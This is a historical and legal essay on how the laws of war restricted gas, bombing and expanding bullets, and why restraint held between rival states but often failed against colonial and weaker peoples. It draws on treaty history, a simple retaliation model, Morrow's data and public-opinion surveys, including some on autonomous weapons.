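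American officers disagreed about what the code allowed, and Crane complained that many had been too generous. The army tried many prisoners before military commissions instead of shooting them on capture. Between September 1900 and June 1901, it executed 79 people and sentenced 164 to ten years or more in prison, according to *Lawless Wars of Empire?*. So the army did apply the laws of war in the Philippines, but those laws gave captured guerrillas little protection.

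### Air policing and the 1933 proposal

After the First World War, Britain governed Iraq under a League of Nations mandate. Suppressing a revolt there in 1920 cost about £40 million, more than the government was willing to spend again. In October 1922 the Royal Air Force took over the country's defence with eight squadrons. Officials called this method air control or air policing.

A British official would first demand, for example, that a tribe pay its taxes, hand over wanted men or end its raids. If the tribe refused, aircraft dropped leaflets announcing when bombing would start. Pilots then attacked houses, herds and crops until the leaders gave in. Like the Punjab system that Frere had criticised, this punished everyone in the tribe for what some members had done.

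Supporters said that air policing saved money, that a marching column would have killed more people on both sides, and that warnings gave villagers time to leave. But pilots could not count the dead from the air, and not every family could read a leaflet or move its animals in time. Air Commodore Lionel Charlton, the senior staff officer in Iraq, gave up his post in protest in 1924 after seeing bomb victims in a hospital at Diwaniya.

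The League of Nations' disarmament conference opened in Geneva in 1932, when many Europeans feared that bombers would destroy their cities in the next war. In March 1933 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, presented a draft treaty. Article 34 would have committed the parties to "the complete abolition of bombing from the air", except "for police purposes in certain outlying regions".

The exception had two limits. "Police purposes" classed the bombing as law enforcement, although no police force in Britain would have bombed people to collect taxes. "Outlying regions" confined it to places such as Iraq's mountains and India's north-west frontier. Bombing was to be abolished mainly because it killed civilians, and it killed them on the frontier too. If Britain had argued only that bombing was quicker and cheaper than a ground campaign, European air forces could have made the same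 argument for bombing in their own wars.

Lord Londonderry, Britain's air minister during the negotiations, told the House of Lords in 1935 that he had had the "utmost difficulty" in preserving the bomber even for the frontiers of India and the Middle East. Other delegations objected to the exception, but it was only one of the conference's problems. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the draft never became law.

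### Gas in Iraq and Morocco

Historians disagree about whether British forces also used gas in Iraq. In a May 1919 memorandum, Winston Churchill, then war secretary, wrote that he was "strongly in favour of using poisoned gas against uncivilised tribes". The memorandum shows that he had mainly tear gas in mind but does not establish that anyone used gas. Charles Townshend wrote in 1986 that the army had fired gas shells during the 1920 revolt, and later authors repeated the claim.

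R. M. Douglas, in *Did Britain Use Chemical Weapons in Mandatory Iraq?* (2009), traced the claim that Britain had used gas in Iraq to a mistaken Air Ministry letter of 1921. He found that tear-gas shells, an occasion to use them and official permission had each existed at some point, but never all at once. Douglas has the stronger case, because a second-hand letter is poor evidence that artillery fired particular shells. British leaders were clearly willing to use gas, however.

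The evidence about Spain is much firmer. In 1921 Berber forces under Abd el-Krim destroyed a Spanish army at Annual, in the Rif mountains of northern Morocco. Sebastian Balfour's *Deadly Embrace* (2002) draws on Spanish military archives to document the gas campaign that followed, in which aircraft dropped mustard gas on villages and markets. Mustard gas is an oily liquid that blisters skin, eyes and lungs and can stay dangerous on the ground for days. According to Wikipedia's *Geneva Protocol*, Spain used chemical weapons in the Rif as late as 1927. Another version of the article also lists France as a user, but the evidence for that is thinner.

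### The 1925 Geneva Protocol

Spain signed the Geneva Protocol, a new treaty against gas, in June 1925, in the middle of this campaign. The Protocol opens by stating that "the general opinion of the civilized world" has justly condemned gas warfare, and aims for a ban that everyone will accept. Its parties accept the ban, extend it to bacteriological weapons and agree to be bound "as between themselves".

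Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that this phrase made the Protocol a contract between its parties, so they had no duty under it towards colonies, insurgent groups or states that had not joined. If one party used gas, its victim could reply with gas. The Protocol banned only the use of gas, so states could keep stocks ready to retaliate.

Many governments spelled out these limits in reservations, which are conditions that a state attaches when it joins a treaty. Hansard (1955) prints the two that Britain made when it ratified in 1930. Britain would be bound only towards states that had also joined, and it would no longer be bound towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the ban. France, the Soviet Union, India and Chile made the same two reservations. States have since withdrawn most of these reservations.

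Britain and France also applied the Protocol to their colonies, according to notes attached to a US copy of the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* (1925). The ban would have protected a village in British Kenya from Italian gas, but not from British gas during a rebellion, because only one side of the rebellion was a party to the treaty.

The Protocol could not have helped the people of the Rif, because it took effect in 1928 and Spain ratified it in August 1929, according to Verdragenbank's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*, the Dutch government's treaty record. Even an earlier ratification would not have bound Spain there, since no government recognised Abd el-Krim's republic as a state. Japan had signed the Protocol by the time it used gas against Seediq rebels in Taiwan in 1930, but did not ratify it until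 1970.

### Ethiopia

Ethiopia was a recognised state and had belonged to the League since 1923. Italy had ratified the Protocol in April 1928, and Ethiopia joined it just before the Italian invasion, though official records disagree on the date. The ICRC's *Protection contre la guerre chimique*, a notice from 1935, records that Ethiopia's legation in Paris notified France of its accession, without reservations, on 18 September that year. The Dutch record gives 7 October, probably because an accession took effect only when France notified the other parties.

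Italy invaded on 3 October, so Ethiopia may not have been a full party to the treaty for the first four days of the war. This does not change whether the ban applied to the gas attacks, because the earliest well-attested one came on 22 December. Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, found no sign that Italy had made a reservation to the treaty. The ban therefore covered Italy's use of gas against Ethiopian soldiers on any reading of the treaty.

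The gas attacks began when an Ethiopian offensive cut some Italian supply lines. Italian aircraft dropped tear gas and asphyxiating gas over the Takkaze valley, then mustard gas bombs, and later sprayed mustard gas from tanks mounted under the aircraft. Ethiopian soldiers were especially vulnerable because they wore light clothing and sandals or went barefoot. The Ethiopian government listed thirteen attacks between 22 December and early April, including several on Quoram. The Italian army also used gas to guard the flanks of its advance and to break up retreating forces.

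A US military intelligence bulletin of 1941 put the total at 4,336 mustard gas bombs and 540 filled with a second irritant. Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. A Soviet study attributed 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to chemical weapons, while Emperor Haile Selassie told the League that mustard gas had killed tens of thousands. Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish reliable numbers.

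Italy argued that the Protocol did not forbid gas in retaliation for war crimes. It accused Ethiopian troops of using dum-dum bullets and of savagery towards non-combatants. Some of the complaints had substance, as a Belgian officer who had advised the Ethiopians testified that they had mutilated Italian prisoners. But the Protocol does not mention bullets or prisoners, and even if it was a contract that stopped binding one side once the other used gas, Ethiopia had used none.

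The chronology also counts against the excuse. On 27 October, Mussolini justified gas as a last resort "to overcome enemy resistance", according to archival documents cited in *Force versus law* (1998). He did not mention the enemy's methods of war until 28 December, six days after the Takkaze attack. On 9 January he gave only "in case of necessity" as his justification.

In September 1935, before the invasion, Italy applied the standard of civilisation to Ethiopia, telling the League that slavery and disorder disqualified the country from being treated as an equal. Yet it defended its use of gas as retaliation, rather than claiming that Ethiopians were outside the Protocol. Its forces also sometimes made captured foreign medical staff sign statements denying that Italy had used gas. Membership gave Ethiopia a legal case and forced Italy to find an excuse, but it did not stop the attacks.

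The League could have acted on that case. On 7 October its Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the League's Covenant, and economic sanctions followed in November. The sanctions left out oil, and Britain and France kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Both governments hoped for Italian support against Germany. From 30 December, Ethiopia protested to the League about Italy's use of gas. In April 1936 the Council reminded Italy and Ethiopia that the Protocol bound them, but added no penalty for breaking it. The Italian army took Addis Ababa in May, and the League ended its sanctions in July.

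The United States had not ratified the Protocol and used this as a reason to stay out. In a telegram of 27 March 1936, *The Secretary of State to the Minister Resident in Ethiopia (Engert)*, Cordell Hull wrote that a country outside the treaty was "scarcely in a position to use its good offices". He added that the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare did not apply between Italy and Ethiopia because Italy had signed but not ratified it.

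The ICRC had delegates in Ethiopia and first-hand reports of gas injuries, but it did not publicly condemn the attacks. Its president said at a meeting that July that the committee had kept silent because "we did not know the truth". The head of its secretariat, Etienne Clouzot, had access to all the reports but doubted them, and had accepted an Italian decoration a month after the invasion. In 1996, Italy officially admitted using the gas.

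## Why restraint holds between rivals and fails against the weak

Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers, who had no gas to use in return. A few years later Germany and Britain both entered the Second World War with stocks of gas, and neither used it on the other's troops. Governments may hold back because the enemy can retaliate, or because they see the enemy as an equal. It is hard to tell which from colonial wars, because the peoples whom European governments called savages were usually also the least able to retaliate.

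### A model of retaliation

Fear of retaliation can restrain even a government that cares nothing for its victims. A small repeated game with invented numbers illustrates how.

A war lasts many rounds, and in each round a government can use a banned weapon or refrain. Five quantities matter:

- g is the government's gain per round from using the weapon.
- L is its loss per round when the victim retaliates.
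- r is the chance, between 0 and 1, that the victim can retaliate.
- δ (delta) is the weight the government gives to the next round compared with the present one.
- s is the cost per round that others impose on it, such as courts or voters.

Suppose the government uses the weapon once. It gains g and pays s straight away. In the next round it can expect to lose rL, which counts for δrL now because the loss comes later. Its net gain is therefore g − s − δrL. Refraining pays when that figure is zero or less, which gives the condition

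g ≤ s + δrL

Using the weapon in every round leads to the same condition, because each use brings the same gain and the same expected loss one round later.

Let g = 2, L = 5 and δ = 0.9, and suppose that nobody outside the war imposes a penalty, so s = 0. Against a peer that is certain to retaliate (r = 1), the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 × 5 = 4.5, which exceeds the gain of 2, so the government refrains. Against a weak opponent with a one-in-ten chance of retaliating (r = 0.1), the same government, no more ruthless than before, expects to lose only 0.45 and uses the weapon. Outsiders would have to impose a penalty of at least 1.55 per round to stop it.

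The model leaves out a lot. It assumes the same gain, g, against every opponent, but gas does more damage to soldiers who have no protective equipment. A strong army may also be able to beat a weak one without any banned weapon, which would make g smaller. A government that expects to win within weeks has little reason to worry about the next round. The model also assumes that both sides always know who broke the rule, but soldiers sometimes break rules against orders, and the enemy may mistake this for policy and reply in kind.

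The model also leaves out any concern the government might have for its victims. If the government counted their suffering against its own payoff, that amount would be added to s and δrL on the right-hand side of the condition. A government that saw its weak enemy as an equal, and put that amount at 1.55 or more per round, would refrain without any outside pressure.

In practice, fear of retaliation and respect for an equal can be hard to separate. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* describes soldiers who are told to treat prisoners humanely "because that's what makes us different". On this view, the soldiers still act on a kind of reciprocity, because they hope the enemy or the world will see them as lawful and worthy of the same treatment.

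### Reciprocity in wars between states

The political scientist James Morrow carried out the most thorough test of the retaliation explanation. For *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009), he and his assistants studied the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, at the start of the twentieth century, to the Gulf War of 1991. They split each war into pairs of enemies and used historical accounts to rate how each side treated the other on nine issues, including gas, bombing, prisoners, the wounded and civilians.

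The record was mixed. Of the 947 cases with real evidence, 41 per cent were rated as having no violations, 32 per cent as having only minor violations or infrequent major ones, and 21 per cent as having frequent major violations. In the remaining 6 per cent, a side had more or less ignored the rule.

Enemies tended to behave alike. In more than 90 per cent of cases, the two sides' ratings on an issue were no more than one level apart on this four-level scale. Morrow estimated that once one side had broken a rule, there was an almost five in six chance that the other would break it within five days, though he could not show that every such violation was retaliation. Because each side's conduct affects the other's, a simple comparison would exaggerate reciprocity, so his main analysis corrected for this statistically.

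Treaties mattered mostly when both sides had ratified them. In those cases, reciprocal responses were 28 to 162 per cent stronger than in others, depending on the comparison. The effect on overall conduct was much smaller. Before any adjustment, there was full compliance in 42 per cent of cases where both sides had ratified and 39 per cent of the rest. Morrow's explanation is that when both sides ratify, each knows what the other has accepted and what it will treat as a breach. He repeated the main finding in his later book, *Order within Anarchy*.

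Morrow had already reported in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) that ratification by one side alone improved the conduct of democracies but made little difference to other governments. Democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty had the worst record of any group. About a third of that effect came from aerial bombing, which democracies practised on a large scale and no treaty in force covered. Morrow took this as evidence against moral restraint, since a government that thought a practice wrong should have avoided it with or without a treaty.

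A reciprocity clause left outsiders without a legal claim. These results suggest that it also left them without the shared commitment that made retaliation a more effective deterrent.

Some of Morrow's cases fit the retaliation model closely. He identified seventeen in which one side began frequent major violations much earlier in a war than his statistics predicted. In at least eleven, the violator stood to gain even if the victim retaliated in kind. Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians when Ethiopia had too few aircraft to bomb back. Japan used gas extensively from 1937 against China, which had no chemical weapons.

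Restraint without the threat of retaliation was rare. Morrow listed sixteen cases in which one side broadly kept a rule while its enemy committed frequent major violations. In most, the side that kept the rule had little means of retaliating. He counted only seven in which that side seemed to have chosen restraint, mostly in its treatment of wounded enemies.

Relative power had no substantial effect on compliance, which fits less well with the retaliation explanation. If states abuse opponents too weak to retaliate, stronger states should have behaved much worse. They behaved only somewhat worse, and only where the two sides had not both ratified the treaty.

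Part of the answer may be that general strength is a poor measure of r. On the day Japan surrendered in 1945, officers at Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen, two months after US bombers had burned much of the city. The officers took revenge for bombing by killing prisoners, but Morrow found little sign that states regularly answered one practice with a different one. They usually replied to gas with gas and to bombing with bombing. A country with a large army but no gas might therefore be unable to deter a gas attack.

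A bigger problem is that Morrow studied only wars between states. The Rif, Aceh and India's north-west frontier are not in the data, so his figures leave out most of the opponents with the lowest r. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, the legal scholar Adam Chilton adds that most wars are now fought within countries, and that nearly every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions, so ratification no longer reveals much about what a government intends to do.

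### Civilians and prisoners

Civilians were the worst protected group in Morrow's data. He gave two reasons. The first is that any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian without orders, whereas soldiers can fire gas shells only if commanders supply them. The second is that civilians often cannot retaliate against an army.

In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Valentino, Huth and Croco statistically analyzed all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that states which had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than states which had not. This held for democracies, and for wars in which both sides were party to the treaty.

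The two studies conflict less than they seem. The treaties Morrow studied work by making retaliation more predictable, which does little for people who cannot retaliate. In Valentino, Huth and Croco's account, armies killed civilians when they thought doing so would force an early surrender or damage war production. The killing was worse in long wars, wars of attrition, wars against insurgents and wars for expansive aims. In the model's terms, g was high and r was low.

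The same study counts against the idea that restraint depends on seeing the enemy as an equal, because ethnic or religious differences between the two sides did not explain how many civilians they killed. In *A Particular Difference*, Fazal and Greene (2015) replied that earlier researchers had measured the wrong difference. The law of war began as an agreement among Europeans, so Fazal and Greene looked at whether a European state was fighting a non-European one. When they added this factor to three earlier analyses, including Morrow's and *Covenants Without the Sword*, they found more targeting of civilians in such wars.

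That is the best statistical evidence for a divide between insiders and outsiders, and it matches the history of the standard of civilisation. But many of these non-European states also had fewer aircraft and no gas. Morrow's analysis included relative power, which partly addresses this problem, but general power is not the same as the ability to retaliate with the same weapons.

A better test would be a strong enemy whom the other side despised, and Germany's war with the Soviet Union comes close. According to Chilton's review, about 100,000 prisoners from the Western powers died in German camps, or 4 per cent of those held. More than three million Soviet prisoners died, or 57 per cent. Morrow points out that the Soviet Union had not ratified the treaties on prisoners or shown that it would follow them. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the Nazi leadership regarded Slavs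 as racially inferior and planned the eastern war accordingly.

Yet Germany never made general use of gas on the battlefield against the Red Army, which had chemical weapons of its own. It did kill Soviet prisoners with gas at Auschwitz. Neither racial contempt nor the risk of chemical retaliation explains both facts alone. Contempt helps explain why Germany was willing to kill on such a scale, and the risk of retaliation helps explain why it held back on the battlefield.

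### Public attitudes to foreign victims

Voters are one possible source of s. If they care less about some victims than others, a government will lose less support for using a weapon against a people its voters look down on, and that people will have less protection even from a government that considers only its own interests. Survey experiments can test this by giving randomly chosen groups slightly different scenarios.

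The best-known survey experiment is Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In 2015 they asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war with Iran. Respondents chose between continuing a ground invasion that would kill an estimated 20,000 US soldiers and dropping a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city, which would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians. They report in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* that 56 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. In a separate group that read about a conventional air strike killing as many civilians, 67 per cent preferred the strike to the invasion.

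Respondents also said whether they would support the president's decision even if they would have chosen differently. Just over 59 per cent would have backed a nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 Iranian civilians or two million, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. A president who expected that reaction would have little reason to fear voters' disapproval.

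These comparisons changed the weapon and the number of deaths but kept Iran as the enemy, so they cannot show whether respondents would have spared the people of another country. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggested that deep hatred of Iran might explain the results, citing respondents' written answers. Alternatively, most people might sacrifice any foreign city to save 20,000 of their own soldiers. They would still be favoring an in-group, but one that excluded all foreigners, including Europeans.

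In 2020, Carpenter and Montgomery repeated a key question from Sagan and Valentino's study, with variations, and reached more optimistic conclusions. More than 80 per cent of their respondents said that civilians should never be the object of attack, according to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*. The same person could say this and still approve of the attack in Sagan and Valentino's scenario. Many people accept a general rule but make an exception when following it would have serious consequences, and in that scenario the consequences were very serious.

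Later work confirms that foreign deaths matter to Americans. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) showed 1,046 adults descriptions of military strikes that varied at random in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. The number of deaths had the largest effect on support. Even when the deaths were equal, respondents found cyber attacks the most acceptable and nuclear weapons the least. In an earlier experiment, Allison and colleagues had found that concern about civilian casualties extended even to North Koreans.

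*Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) reports two studies in which Lushenko and colleagues varied the target of a US drone strike. Changing the target's skin colour, location, sex, gender role or race did not raise support for a strike. This does not prove that race is irrelevant, because people may hide prejudice in surveys. But support was highest among respondents who had learned none of these details. Lushenko thinks that knowing more about a target may make people less willing to approve the killing. If so, people far away may be unprotected because voters know nothing about them, even if voters do not believe they are inferior.

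### Public attitudes to military AI

*Mind over Metal*, a recent study by Rosendorf and three colleagues, applies similar questions to weapons that use AI. In an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, the researchers told some respondents that the opponent was a terrorist group and others that it was an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the type of opponent made no significant difference to support for autonomous weapons. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did affect support, in similar ways across the four countries.

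This result weakens the idea that people abandon restraint once they hear the word "terrorist". It is weaker evidence about restraint toward people whom a public regards as inferior, because both opponents were dangerous aggressors. A fairer test of the colonial pattern would compare two equally threatening enemies, only one of whom respondents saw as similar to themselves.

In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who thought AI was beneficial were the most likely to approve of military uses, followed by those with hawkish views on foreign policy. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. The survey did not vary the enemy, so it cannot show that distrust caused the support, but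 it suggests that some people judge military AI partly by the rival they expect to face.

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 39 per cent of Americans favoured the United States developing autonomous AI weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When the question supposed that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53 per cent. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that US defence officials make the same argument about competition with China. The poll concerned building weapons, not using them, and "other countries" meant potential rivals. Still, it shows that a sizeable group wants restraint only as long as others show it too.

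Chilton's experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* found something similar for the laws of war in general, giving qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect reciprocity. This kind of public opinion protects rivals better than the weak, because an opponent with no advanced weapons has nothing to offer in exchange for restraint.

### What would widen a restraint norm

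If fear of retaliation is the main reason for restraint, a rule worded to cover everyone will not by itself protect weak people. Unless they acquire the means to retaliate, they depend on third parties to raise s, the outside penalty, for example through courts and treaties. The penalty also has to be large enough to change the decision. In the example above, 1.55 per round would be enough, but 1 would not. The League of Nations' sanctions on Italy were too weak to stop the gas attacks in Ethiopia. This protection should also weaken when third parties lose interest or need the violator as an ally.

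If restraint depends instead on seeing the enemy as an equal, weak peoples gain protection when those who hold the weapon come to see them as equals. That change should affect several practices at once. A government that had stopped thinking of a people as savages would have no reason to stop using gas against them but keep bombing their villages to collect taxes.

The two routes can reinforce each other, because voters and judges who see the victims as equals are more likely to punish a government for harming them. But a government that fears only consequences imposed by others can avoid them by hiding what it does, while one that regards the victims as equals has a reason to hold back even when nobody will find out.

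## How weapons law came to protect more people

In 1948, as governments were revising the Geneva Conventions after the Second World War, the ICRC proposed a draft article that would apply the law of war to all internal conflicts, "especially cases of civil war, colonial conflicts, or wars of religion". Delegates removed those words the same year, and no treaty included a comparable phrase until 1977. Most of the expansion of protection since 1949 has come through texts and rulings that never mention colonies.

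### Common Article 3

The Geneva Conventions before 1949 dealt only with wars between states. *The adoption of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* (Burra, 2026) traces attempts to extend them to civil wars. In 1946, a conference of Red Cross societies proposed applying the rules on prisoners and the wounded to these wars. A year later, government experts recommended extending the conventions' principles to civil war in the "home or colonial territory" of a party, provided the other side obeyed them too. Some Western states objected to any mention of colonial conflicts. The final text, Common Article 3, refers to armed conflict "not of an international character" on the territory of a party, without mentioning colonies, and has no reciprocity clause.

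According to *The Great Humanitarian* (2019), a study of Western and Soviet archives, the Soviet delegation worked closely with the ICRC and gave essential support to limits on colonial warfare. The Soviet Union had no overseas colonies, so it could embarrass Britain and France with little harm to itself. It also opposed stronger enforcement, which left some of the new protections weak.

Common Article 3 protects people who are not fighting, including fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. It forbids both sides to murder or torture them, take them hostage or execute them without a fair trial. Delegates in 1949 called it a "Convention in miniature", according to the ICRC's commentary, *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2016). But it has no rules on weapons, and it does not make captured rebels prisoners of war, so a government can still put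 them on trial for rebelling.

India and some other new states took the article to cover wars against colonial rule. Burra points out that by treating such a war as internal, they conceded that the colony was part of the colonial power's territory and that the people fighting for independence were rebels. A colonial government could also deny that there was an armed conflict. France ratified the conventions in 1951 and then described its war in Algeria as an operation to maintain order, while its troops tortured prisoners.

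### Wars against colonial rule

In 1977, Article 1(4) of Additional Protocol I reclassified wars "against colonial domination and alien occupation and against racist regimes" (quoted by Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation) as international. Fighters in such a war can qualify as prisoners of war, and the Protocol's ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering protects them in battle.

Newly independent states pushed for the clause. *How international humanitarian law develops* records that more than 120 states took part in the conference that drafted it between 1974 and 1977, alongside national liberation movements. A committee passed the clause in 1974 by 70 votes to 21, with 13 abstentions. Most Western states voted against it. In the final vote in 1977, only Israel opposed the article, and eleven states abstained.

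The United States "vehemently" opposed the clause, according to Sassòli's *Use and Abuse of the Laws of War*, and has never ratified the Protocol. Western critics objected that the law of war should treat both sides alike, whatever they are fighting for. This objection has some merit. The clause protects people because of their cause, so a guerrilla fighting a colonial governor gains much more protection than one fighting a home-grown dictator, even though a bullet would injure both in the same way.

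The clause also came late. *The view of the past in international humanitarian law (1860–2020)* observes that recognising colonial wars as international could have had considerable impact in 1949, but that by 1977 decolonisation was largely over. Portugal had already given up its African wars. The drafters had South Africa and Israel most clearly in mind, but South Africa joined the treaty only in 1995, after apartheid had ended, and Israel has not joined. Switzerland, which administers the treaty, first accepted a movement's declaration under the Protocol in 2015, from the Polisario Front, which wants independence from Morocco for Western Sahara.

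### Bans that apply whoever the enemy is

Two later treaties dropped the reciprocity of the 1925 Geneva Protocol and banned the stockpiles it had allowed. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses almost the same phrase to ban developing, making and keeping biological weapons. It does not explicitly mention their use, but its members confirmed in 1996 that the ban covers it.

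States with large arsenals led the effort to ban biological and chemical weapons. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, the United States renounced its own biological weapons the following year, and the Soviet Union then agreed to negotiate a text. The talks on chemical weapons took two more decades, and Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s made them more urgent. The resulting treaties extended protection to everyone, including stateless people and people whose own government might attack them.

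A ban on possessing a weapon is hard to limit to an in-group, because an army without gas cannot use it on anyone. By contrast, an army that stocks expanding bullets can issue them for one campaign and withhold them in the next.

The new treaties also made the 1925 reservations pointless, since a state that had promised never to hold gas could not lawfully retaliate with it. Ireland withdrew its reservations in 1972, France in 1996 and Russia in 2001. Britain gave up the right to retaliate with biological weapons in 1991 and with chemical weapons in 2002. These withdrawals protected people whose own government, or one of its allies, had used gas first, but not people without a state, whom the Protocol's text left out.

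### The Tadić decision

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, for crimes committed against civilians and prisoners in Bosnia in 1992. His lawyers argued that the laws of war in the tribunal's charter applied only to wars between states and that this war was internal. The appeal judges rejected the argument in October 1995, writing that "what is inhumane, and consequently proscribed, in international wars, cannot but be inhumane" in civil strife. Raffalovich had argued much the same about "savages" in 1899, but the judges' reasoning was part of a binding judgment.

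The judges also needed evidence that states accepted the principle as custom, and for weapons they relied mainly on how states reacted to reports in 1988 that Iraq had gassed its Kurdish citizens. The twelve members of the European Community condemned the attacks, and the German parliament rejected the view that a government could use gas on its own territory because the 1925 Protocol did not expressly forbid it. The US State Department acknowledged doubts about whether the Protocol covered internal wars, but held that custom barred gas attacks on civilians in such wars. Several Arab governments and Turkey disputed the American accusation but did not claim that such attacks would have been lawful. Iraq denied the charge and reaffirmed the Protocol.

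That is good evidence for a customary ban on gas, but weaker evidence for the judges' wider statement that the weapons bans of international war now also apply to internal wars. The judges based that statement largely on principle and on a declaration by a group of experts, and they added that only some rules had carried over, and only in their "general essence". Still, rebels and civilians facing their own government now had a ruling in their favor, and commanders who broke these rules could face prison.

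### The 2001 amendment on conventional weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has separate protocols for particular weapons. By 2001, its rules on mines and booby traps applied in internal wars, but its protocols on incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays cannot detect did not.

The United States proposed extending the protocols of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to internal armed conflicts. Maresca (2002), in *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, reports that some states resisted this at the first review conference in 1995 and 1996, but none did in 2001. The amended Article 1 applies the existing protocols to conflicts covered by Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions and binds "each party to the conflict", which includes rebels as well as governments. Future protocols can set their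 own scope.

The amendment took effect in May 2004 and has 94 parties, according to *Convention prohibiting Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), amended Article 1, 2001* (2001), an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. It binds only the states that ratify it, as the Arms Control Association, a US research group, noted at the time. The amendment also excludes riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence", and preserves a government's right to restore order "by all legitimate means". The Holy See evidently saw a possible loophole there, because when it accepted the amendment it declared that states must read those words in conformity with humanitarian law, as Verdragenbank records.

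### The bullet ban after 1899

None of these treaties changed the 1899 declaration, which still contains its reciprocity clause, but the ban widened through later law. In 2005 the ICRC published a study of customary law whose Rule 77 prohibits bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, in both international and internal wars. The ICRC cannot create customary law because it is not a state, but courts and governments increasingly treat the study as highly authoritative, according to *Assessing the authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study* (2022).

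Criminal law changed more slowly. The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, made it a war crime to use expanding bullets, as defined in 1899, but only in international wars. Under that provision, a commander could not be tried for ordering their use against rebels at home.

In 2010, at a conference in Kampala, the court's members closed most of this gap by adopting a Belgian proposal to add expanding bullets, poison and poison gas to the list for internal wars. The resolution recorded an understanding that using the bullets is a crime only if the person does so to aggravate suffering uselessly. The amendment binds only the members that accept it. So more than a century after Ardagh's speech, the law could punish the use of such a bullet on a tribal rebel, but only if prosecutors proved that the user had this purpose.

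The United States accepts a narrower restriction. It never joined the 1899 declaration, and a 2013 Defense Department review concluded that the declaration does not reflect customary law. The United States holds that expanding bullets are not banned as such and are unlawful only if designed to cause superfluous injury. The department's law of war manual cites Captain Crozier's objections of 1899 and takes widespread police use as a sign that states do not consider the bullets inherently inhumane. In 2015 the department invited bids for a new army pistol that could fire expanding bullets.

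British, Canadian and Australian military manuals prohibit expanding bullets. Even if customary law also prohibits them, the United States can plausibly claim to be a persistent objector. However, its position does not revive the colonial exemption, because the American test depends on the wound and, unlike the 1899 text, applies equally to any enemy.

### The exception for policing

Police forces in many countries, including Switzerland, France and the United States, fire expanding bullets and use tear gas, both of which armies are forbidden to use as methods of war. Critics find it perverse for a government to treat its citizens worse than enemy soldiers, since the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that considerations of humanity are "even more exacting in peace than in war". The fullest defence of these different rules is *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited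 in the conduct of hostilities* (2017).

Its first argument is that a common police pistol bullet, even if it stops inside the body, deposits less energy there than the ordinary jacketed rifle bullet that the delegates of 1899 found acceptable. The pistol bullet carries 490 joules in total. The modified British rifle bullet of the 1890s left the barrel with 3,136 joules. A jacketed rifle bullet deposited about 20 per cent of its energy in the body, or roughly 630 joules, while a dum-dum deposited about 80 per cent, or some 2,500 joules at close range. With surgical care, about 12 per cent of people with a 500-joule abdominal wound die, against more than half of those with a 3,000-joule wound.

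The figures are persuasive for pistols, but they do not justify different rules for police and soldiers. A soldier's pistol is no more powerful than a police officer's, and police snipers use rifles. In 2000 a Swiss police sniper used a military rifle and an expanding bullet to kill an armed man who had barricaded himself in his flat.

For rifles, the case for letting police use expanding bullets rests on the rules about when to shoot. Soldiers may shoot enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, unless those fighters have surrendered or can no longer fight. Under UN principles, police may intentionally kill only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. An expanding bullet helps in such an emergency because it is more likely to stop the attacker at once and less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. This is a better argument, though it depends on police obeying the rule.

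The same emergencies occur in war. *The Law of Weaponry When Applied to Non-International Armed Conflicts* suggests that expanding bullets may be the preferred weapon against someone about to detonate a bomb. The 2017 defence would allow them in a planned hostage rescue. But it warns against issuing them to troops who both fight and keep order, because a soldier with two kinds of cartridge may load the wrong one, a problem the British army also faced in the 1890s.

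The effect of tear gas depends on the dose, which is the concentration in the air multiplied by the minutes of exposure. For CS, a common tear gas, the lowest estimate of a lethal dose is 2,500 times the highest estimate of the dose that disables. For the nerve agent sarin, the ratio is only two. But CS can still reach a lethal dose in a closed space. American soldiers in Vietnam threw CS grenades into shelters and tunnels, and by one calculation a single grenade produced a lethal dose in a ten-cubic-metre shelter in under two minutes. In Egypt in 2013, 37 prisoners died after police fired tear gas into the van holding them.

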